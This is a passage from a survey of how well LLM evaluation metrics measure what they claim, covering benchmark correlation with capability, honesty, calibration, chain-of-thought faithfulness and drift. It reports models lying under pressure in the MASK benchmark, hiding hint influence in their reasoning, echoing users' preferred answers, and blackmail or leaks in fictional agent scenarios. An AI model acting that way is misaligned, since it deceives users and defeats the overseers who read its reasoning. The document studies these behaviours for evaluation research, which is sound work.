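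TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the capability score. If one component explains 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at roughly √0.71, or 0.84. TruthfulQA was therefore about as closely tied to capability as the benchmarks used to compute the score.

Two measures of calibration differed widely in their correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96.

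The difference arises because the Brier score includes more than calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated. For right and wrong outcomes, their Brier scores are

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Lower Brier scores are better, so the first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

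### Removing capability from a correlation

Two truthfulness benchmarks may agree only because both track capability. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains when capability is held constant. Suppose the two benchmarks correlate at 0.65 across models, and their correlations with a capability score are 0.80 and 0.70. If capability were the only link between them, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The partial correlation is

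(0.65 − 0.56) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.21.

Most of the apparent convergence came from capability. Even the remaining partial correlation of 0.21 may be too high, because controlling for an imperfect capability score removes only part of capability's influence. If the score's reliability were 0.86, correcting for its measurement error would reduce the partial correlation to about zero.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied the rank version of this method to benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. After the adjustment for capability, its scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This is good evidence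 of convergence, although the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

Wang and colleagues found that three safety scores had adjusted correlations of at most 0.23 in magnitude with success at ordinary retail tasks. They are right not to claim discriminant validity from these small correlations, because with about 20 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62.

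Small samples can also produce correlations by chance. Across the first seven models, AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.64 with a score from R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. This suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

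As with calibration, the correlation with capability depended on how the score was calculated. R-Judge's main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also a poor measure of judgement on R-Judge, because labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models achieved.

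### Honesty by design

Researchers can also try to build benchmarks that separate reliability from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as whether a model's beliefs match the truth, and honesty as whether its statements match its beliefs. They put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release. They then find its belief by asking about the same fact several times without any pressure, and count the statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

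Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The design clearly separated honesty from accuracy, but the negative correlation may partly come from the scoring. The main honesty score is one minus the share of all examples with a lie, and a model cannot lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each contradict half of their beliefs, but the weaker one has consistent beliefs on 60% of the examples and the stronger one on 90%. The weaker model would score 70% and the stronger one 55%, only because the weaker model has fewer consistent beliefs.

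Scores on other benchmarks that measure what models tend to do, rather than what they know, also correlate weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents for unsafe behaviour, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models in blind comparisons.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and four on which models seemed to lose marks for the format of their answers. They then compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

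Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal, safety detection or bias, often had correlations close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated more strongly, but the labels did little to distinguish them, because reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others.

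Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. For pairs with the same label, separate scores raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, the gain was 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The data therefore don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

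The weak agreement among safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. "Bias" may cover several faults that need not occur together. In that case, the benchmarks could all be sound, and the shared label would be an example of the jingle fallacy, in which different things are assumed to be the same because they share a name. Desai and colleagues also make this point. They are less convincing when they treat refusal and over-refusal as well-separated concepts. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests did badly on answering harmless ones, and a single trait, readiness to refuse, would produce that pattern.

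### The effect of score format

They also tested for method variance by asking whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a way of scoring. Using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two had the same concept label and whether they had the same format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a reference, or free answers marked by an LLM judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

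The second result is weaker than it looks. LLM judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so format and concept almost coincide. The analysis also treats reasoning and comprehension benchmarks as sharing a format, but they may agree because of general capability, in which case the format coefficient would include the effect of capability.

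A cleaner test compares scores within the bias benchmarks. A gender score and a race score from the same benchmark agreed better than two gender scores from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender scores should have agreed better.

None of the 56 benchmarks measures hallucination as such. TruthfulQA is included but classed as "knowledge", and the two summarisation benchmarks are scored by the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary, which does not test whether the summary is faithful to its source. The results therefore apply to hallucination metrics only by analogy. The analogy is close in format, since hallucination metrics also mix multiple-choice questions, matched answers and LLM judges, whose own validity is uncertain.

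### Giving a benchmark a different label

Desai and colleagues propose a simple test for whether a benchmark is mislabelled. They take the average size of its correlations with benchmarks of the concept they suspect it measures, then subtract the average size of its correlations with benchmarks of the concept it is currently said to measure. A positive result favours the new label.

They applied it to the accuracy score of BBQ, which developers often report as their only measure of bias. The result was 0.15 in favour of "reasoning", with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A typical BBQ item pairs the statement that Maria and John often go to the gym together with the question of who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

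That explanation covers only part of the score, because BBQ also has questions whose answer is in the text, and the accuracy score averages these with the ambiguous ones. In *Safetywashing*, performance correlated with capability at 0.77 on the questions with an answer and at −0.37 on the ambiguous ones. The questions with an answer may account for much of the move to "reasoning", and reporting the two kinds separately would be a simple fix.

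The test also cannot show that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, because it does not control for general capability, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and reasoning benchmarks are hard to distinguish from other capability benchmarks. Bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that any with a large capability component would tend to fail the test. It is safer to conclude that BBQ's accuracy score tracks capability more than whatever the other bias benchmarks measure.

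### Size, ability and measurement error

A single capability score also treats a model's size and its abilities as the same thing. Kearns's (2025) thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, separates them with a structured capabilities model, which combines factor analysis with scaling laws. Standard factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores, ignores model size, so its main factor may mostly reflect size. Scaling laws predict scores from size but don't account for measurement error. In the combined model, the number of parameters influences several unobserved abilities, these abilities influence the benchmark scores, and each benchmark adds its own error.

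Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing what model size could predict. Size therefore explains some, but far from all, of the agreement between benchmarks. A truthfulness benchmark could still measure general ability even if its scores were unrelated to size.

In the ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor represented size. But the structured model also transforms the scores, stretching the differences near the guessing level and full marks. With that transformation but no information about size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding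 size changed little.

The structured model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. All 19 tasks test reasoning, so nobody has yet shown that the model works for reliability. Its structure is still a useful guide for testing whether truthfulness is a separate property. A researcher would add several truthfulness benchmarks and check whether they share a factor that neither size nor the other abilities explain.

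### Confidence and accuracy

Self-knowledge is harder to separate from capability, because the usual measures of it change with the difficulty of the task. A model that is always 90% confident has a calibration error of zero on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.30 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the mistakes in either case. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, contrasts such a model with one that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. The second model's calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, which is worse than the first model's zero on the easier questions, even though the second model's confidence identifies every error.

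The AUROC of a model's confidence would be 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second, so it avoids this problem. But it too tends to rise when the task is easier for the model. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. In a choice between two options, such as whether a review is positive or negative, each review gives the model some evidence on a single scale. The evidence follows one bell curve for negative reviews and another for positive ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It can be estimated as

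d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A model that calls 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative reviews positive has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

Evidence far from the cut-off between the two answers justifies more confidence. Among models that base their confidence on all of their evidence in this way and favour neither answer, one with a d′ of 1 has 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66, while one with a d′ of 2 has 84% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80. The second model's AUROC is higher only because its evidence is better.

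Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, the share of the available evidence that the model's confidence reflects. If the model with a d′ of 2 had an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ would be 1 and its M-ratio 0.5. The correction assumes a choice between two options and, in its standard form, bell curves of equal width. Recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy.

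Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 over at least 10,000 trials per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so no model used all of its evidence when rating its confidence.

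Across the nine model-task combinations, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not, as expected if AUROC mostly reflected task difficulty. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio. But when Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. The correction therefore matters most for claims that a model's confidence tracks its correctness better in one subject than in another.

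### Open-ended questions

Most hallucination research uses open-ended questions, which don't offer a choice between two options. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but Cacioli shows that d′ and meta-d′ are then calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays close to 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

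Cacioli instead uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes,

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness),

where H is the entropy of right and wrong answers and I is the mutual information. The model that is always 90% confident scores 0, and the one whose confidence identifies every error scores 1. The division adjusts for the proportion of right answers but not for how much evidence the model had, so this measure does less than the M-ratio does. For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it also ranked them exactly as AUROC did on both of the question sets tested.

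Earlier versions of the study mistakenly reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with a perfect rank correlation of −1. The program that marked the answers had often rejected correct ones inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. The correlation became −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. Correctness labels that depend on answer length can thus create a false relation between how capable a model is and how informative its confidence is, just as they can distort a ranking of detectors.

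### What the adjustment discards

One objection to all these adjustments is that capability may cause reliability. Ren and colleagues accept in *Safetywashing* that the two are intertwined, since more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. If a model makes fewer false statements because it knows more, a score adjusted for capability leaves out what protects its users. For example, if capability fully explains why model A answers 5% of a hospital's questions wrongly and model B 15%, their adjusted scores are equal, but the hospital should still choose A.

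The objection is right about factuality, because knowledge helps a model give true answers. A factuality benchmark that did not correlate with capability would be suspect. A high correlation means only that the benchmark may have little incremental validity, in which case the hospital could use a general capability score instead.

This argument is less persuasive for honesty, self-knowledge or readiness to guess, which a model could have or lack at any level of knowledge. For this reason, the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience excludes questions the model answers correctly. More capable models also sometimes do worse. In *Safetywashing*, more capable chat models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios.

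Statistical analysis cannot determine how much of a correlation is a real effect and how much comes from a fault in the benchmark, because both produce the same numbers. A developer who claims that a training method makes a model more honest can instead run an experiment that compares the model before and after the training. If the honesty score rises while accuracy hardly changes, greater knowledge does not explain the rise.

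## Metrics of whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to decide whether to trust an answer or to catch a model that is cheating at its task. This works only if the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, a property called reasoning faithfulness.

Reasoning faithfulness and source faithfulness are largely different properties, so treating them as one because they share a name is another case of the jingle fallacy. A model's stated reasoning can agree fully with a supplied document even though the model chose its answer because the user hinted at it. A model that writes "I chose 1790 because the user suggested it" may be describing its reasoning accurately even if the document gives a different year.

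### Six tests on one question

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and a model has to choose the train's arrival time from 11:15 (A), 12:05 (B), 12:15 (C) and 12:25 (D). The model writes, "Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40. Another 35 minutes makes 12:15. The answer is C." The table lists several ways researchers could test whether this reasoning is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, credit the first four to Lanham and colleagues (2023).

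| Test | What the researcher does | The reasoning counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the text after "11:40" and asks for the answer | The answer is no longer C |
| Inserted mistake | Changes "11:40" to "11:50" and lets the model continue | The answer changes, for instance to D |
| Filler | Replaces all the reasoning with dots | The answer is no longer C |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | The answer is still C |
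| Planted hint | Adds that a professor thinks the answer is B, and keeps the case only if the model switches to B | The reasoning mentions the professor |
| Internal intervention | Removes internal concepts that are active both when the model answers at once and when it answers after reasoning | The probability of C drops sharply |

These tests can give different results for the same reasoning. A model that can do this sum without writing anything will still answer C after truncation. The truncation test therefore counts its reasoning as unfaithful, even if its internal calculation follows the same two steps, while the paraphrase test counts it as faithful. Truncation measures whether the model needs the text, not whether the text accurately describes the calculation.

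### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Even a single test can give very different results depending on how researchers score it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong option. The models came from nine families and had between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three classifiers to decide whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

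- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested";
- a pipeline that sent any case without a matching pattern to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority;
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The patterns classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended on the kind of hint.

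| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person suggests an answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The answer appears in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The answer comes from an unethical source | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The answer comes from the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

When a person suggested the answer, the pipeline accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected. Kappa was 0.06, close to the maximum of 0.064 that was possible given how often each classifier accepted a case, so the low value need not indicate almost random agreement. The pipeline accepted nearly every case that Sonnet accepted, which suggests that Sonnet applied a stricter version of a similar rule.

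Young illustrates the difference with a model that notes the professor's suggestion of B, works through the chemistry and reports that it "also" arrives at B. The patterns detect a mention of the hint, but Sonnet rejects the case because the text presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. Young concludes that the classifiers measure two constructs, mention of the hint and dependence on it.

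The evidence that the model relied on the hint is its switch to the hinted answer. Even Sonnet judges only whether the text discloses that reliance. A difference in strictness can't explain the classifiers' disagreement over metadata hints, where Sonnet accepted 297 cases that the pipeline rejected and rejected 151 that the pipeline accepted. Sonnet sometimes treated a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. Young had no human labels, so nobody knows which classifier was right more often.

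The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet, whereas Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 using a different prompt and version of the model. These figures provide almost no evidence about whether the model became more faithful.

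The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the researcher searches. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a keyword search found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including the hint.

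### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model may leave out a hint because no short text can include everything that influenced an answer. The paper's title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025, revised 2026), in which Barez, Wu and colleagues warn against treating written reasoning as an explanation without further checks.

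In the main experiments, with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to those cases, it often classed more than 20% as faithful, and up to 60% in one setting. A language model labelled whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Its labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results held when the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning contained none of the hint's words.

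They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.05 when it sees the train question and its original reasoning. Adding the professor's hint while keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but replacing the original reasoning with what the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability to 0.65, so the indirect effect is 0.60. In the experiments, the indirect effect of the professor's hint was reliably different from zero for every small model and dataset, although the reasoning did not mention the professor.

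This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. A made-up argument for B would also raise the probability of B when the model reads it back.

Their other main argument is that models mention the hint if they get enough attempts. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor approached 0.9 for one model, but it hardly rose for two subtler kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava infer from this contrast that some explanations merely left out the professor's hint. But different mention rates alone could explain both results. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. If the chance per explanation were 0.1% for another hint, it would be under 2%.

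### Accuracy in disguise

Truncation tests need many runs of a model, so Lanham and colleagues used a score that needs fewer runs to compare models of different sizes. They measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In the one model family they tested, a model with 13 billion parameters seemed more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

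Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with three other families, all now old. They suspected that weak models repeated their answers because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and divided the original score by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter:

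normalised score = same answer with and without reasoning / same letter after shuffling.

Normalisation greatly lowered the unfaithfulness scores of the weakest models. The remaining differences closely followed accuracy, which explained 74% of the variance in the normalised score but only 2.5% in the original.

Part of the relation is unavoidable, because a model that is usually right both with and without reasoning must often give the same answer. If it answers 90% of questions correctly with reasoning and 85% without it, it must answer at least 75% of them correctly both times. Its answers therefore agree on at least 75% of questions, however faithful its reasoning is.

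The normalisation strengthens the relation further. When four options are reordered, a model that can answer without reasoning picks the same answer in its new position, so it repeats its original letter only about a quarter of the time. Suppose two models both have an original score of 0.6, and both pick A when they can't answer without reasoning. One can answer 20% of the questions, so it repeats its letter on 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8, or 85%, of them. The other can answer 80% and repeats its letter on 40%. Their normalised scores are 0.71 and 1.5, and they differ only because the second model can answer more questions without reasoning.

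The R² of 0.74 therefore probably overstates how closely the original measure tracks accuracy. Bentham and colleagues' criticism still stands, because a model that invents its reasoning can get the same score as one for which the questions are easy. General capability confounds this score, as it does many benchmarks.

### A comparison with human labels

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, which mark model reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. One metric was step removal, which deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfaithful reasoning in 633 responses by two open models.

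| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Number of steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| LLM judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Among right answers, step removal gave reasoning that people considered faithful a lower average score (0.23) than reasoning they considered an after-the-fact justification (0.41), the reverse of the intended order. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model that wrote an argument for an answer it had already fixed depends on that argument.

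Whether an answer was wrong predicted the labels at least as well as any automatic metric except the LLM judge. In the version of the data used, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning belonged to wrong answers, compared with about 52% in an earlier version. The annotators probably knew which answers were right, so their labels may partly record correctness. More importantly, people who read the reasoning can't see what produced the answer either. The reversed AUROC could mean that step removal is a bad metric or that people judge how plausible the reasoning sounds.

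The researchers found the same reversal without annotators. They took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. In telling these cases from ordinary solutions, step removal had AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.25 for the two models. But the ordinary solutions came from problems the models could already solve, where deleting a step should matter less. There is therefore strong evidence that step removal measures dependence on the text, but weaker evidence that it runs opposite to faithfulness.

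### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that all tests that look only at what a model writes measure only self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs fit together. A model's explanations can be consistent with its other outputs without accurately describing its internal computation.

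Researchers still use these tests and call them tests of faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits an explanation so that it supports a different answer, then asks the question again with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer. In the train example, the edited explanation would argue for 12:25, and the model would have to choose D to pass. A model that follows any explanation would pass every time.

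### Looking inside the model

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, instead ask whether information reaches the answer through the written reasoning or directly from the prompt. They require three properties:

- sufficiency: the reasoning is enough to predict the answer;
- completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds little about the answer;
- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

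*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) defines "sufficiency" differently, as the ability of one step alone to recover the answer, and faithful models should score low. The sentence "Another 35 minutes makes 12:15" reveals the answer to the train question, so it would count in favour of the reasoning under the earlier definition but against it under this one.

KL-Nec, one of the necessity metrics proposed by Jia and colleagues, blocks the model's access to its reasoning when it answers and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and blocked answer probabilities. For example, a model might normally give two options probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. If blocking the reasoning changes these to 0.5 each, the score is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.5) = 0.60. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is only 0.05, because the answer hardly depended on the reasoning.

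To check their metrics, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. KL-Nec ranked the models in the opposite order, and they conclude that it is unreliable by itself as a measure of faithfulness. However, acknowledging a hint is closer to completeness than to necessity, and they describe the two as logically independent. Qwen could therefore acknowledge hints more often even if its answers depend less on its reasoning.

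Gradient-based metrics, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token, ranked the two models as expected. This is weak support for their validity, because a metric with no validity has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. They also add up sensitivity over tokens, so the length of the reasoning could influence them. If the answer were equally sensitive to every token, 400 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token question would account for 80% of the total, and 900 tokens would account for 90%.

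The intervention in the last row of the first table comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a list of concepts, most of them inactive. They find the concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, remove them from the direct run, and measure how much the answer's probability drops.

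Across five models and four datasets, the overlap between the two sets of concepts barely predicted this drop. When the overlap was above its median, the drop was above its own median only 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Removing other active concepts had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. The weak link between overlap and drop supports Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction, since the overlap is a form of self-consistency.

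A large drop still does not show that the reasoning was faithful, because the shared concepts may include one that represents the answer itself. The researchers used only cases where both runs gave the same answer. If that answer was C, removing the concept for "C" would lower the probability of C even if the written reasoning were invented. Wang and colleagues also found that the concepts that mattered did not always appear in the text.

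### No record of the true reasoning

If a model says a bridge opened in 1890, researchers can look up the date, but they can't look up why the model gave that answer. The model's internal activity contains everything that led to the answer, but it consists of a vast number of arithmetic operations, which someone has to interpret before comparing them with the stated reasoning. No existing measure of faithfulness is therefore an undisputed standard for judging the others. Researchers instead rely on three substitutes: planted cues, interventions and models whose reasoning they believe they know.

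An experimenter who plants a cue knows one likely cause of the model's answer, but can't tell from the cue whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate. The model may also switch to the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. When Angdembay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B again without hints, it solved 59% of the problems on which it had supposedly needed one. Tests with planted cues also miss causes that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unstated biases and illogical shortcuts in answers to ordinary questions.

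Interventions on the text or the hidden states show what an answer depends on, provided the altered input resembles what the model normally processes. Cutting a sentence in half may change the answer only because models rarely process such text. The indirect effects of the professor's hint show that an answer can depend on reasoning that is a false account of how the model reached that answer.

Models whose reasoning is known provide the closest thing to a real criterion for testing these metrics. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edited the facts that models relied on, mostly by putting false ones in the prompt. For example, one version of a model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. For each version, a good metric should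 give the explanation that matches its edit a higher score than the other explanation.

On questions of this kind, the filler test scored the right explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 28% for Gemma 2 9B. The paraphrase test was the most dependable, yet it beat chance significantly in only five of eight comparisons. No metric beat chance significantly on questions that needed several steps. Scores near zero for some other metrics are weaker evidence against those metrics than they seem, because ties counted as failures. For example, a yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.8%, compared with 82% for the graded version, mostly because it gave both explanations the same mark.

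The criterion is also reliable only if the edits work. The researchers checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation, and on one of the four tasks it did so less than half the time. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models on an artificial task with one reasoning step and controlled the errors in the training data. When errors in the training data's reasoning exceeded a certain level, the models' steps became inconsistent and altering those steps barely changed the answers, so two definitions of unfaithfulness agreed. It is unknown whether they would agree for a large model on a hard problem.

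Researchers can at least test whether artificial examples of unfaithful reasoning resemble those that people identify. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on reasoning that models wrote when told to justify a given answer. The probes detected such reasoning in all seven models tested, but did no better than chance on the human-labelled examples. Probes trained on reasoning that left a hint unmentioned transferred somewhat better for Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.62 on wrong answers, but not for Qwen when the hints came from maths problems. A detector trained on instructed justifications could therefore do well on similar examples and still miss reasoning that people consider unfaithful.

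## What drift metrics measure

Most of the metrics discussed so far score an answer or compare models at one time. Drift metrics are meant to measure change, which matters to anyone who tests a model in March and still relies on it in June. But researchers use "drift" for at least five things, and each requires a different comparison.

| Meaning of "drift" | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Change in a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's servers) | Answers to the same questions on different dates |
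| Variation between identical runs | Several answers to the same question at one time |
| Change over a long conversation | Early and late turns |
| Movement away from a task or its permissions | An agent's actions and its instructions |
| Change in the input data | The questions users ask in different periods |

Suppose researchers ask a hosted model when the Forth Bridge opened, ten times in March and ten times in June. If it answers "1890" every time in March and "1889" every time in June, a metric of variation between identical runs is zero in both months, although every answer has changed. If it instead answers "1890" seven times and "1889" three times in each month, the runs vary a lot, but the proportion of each answer is the same in March and June.

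Accuracy can also fall without any change in the model. If a help desk's model correctly answers 95% of billing questions and 70% of legal questions, its overall accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5% when the share of legal questions rises from 10% to 50%.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured variation between identical runs by sending each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. This ratio doesn't measure how often outputs differ, although Nicholson takes it to mean that GPT-4o mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time. If a model gives one answer in 15 of 30 runs and another in the other 15, the ratio is only 2/30, or 0.07, yet two randomly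 chosen runs differ about half the time.

Nicholson's second metric divides the number of words two outputs share by the number of words that appear in either. Like ROUGE-L, it can give a harmless paraphrase a lower score than a wrong date. Nicholson acknowledges this problem but still calls word overlap a conservative lower bound on drift. If the metric counts harmless paraphrases as drift, it can overestimate drift and so is not a lower bound.

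### The Agent Stability Index

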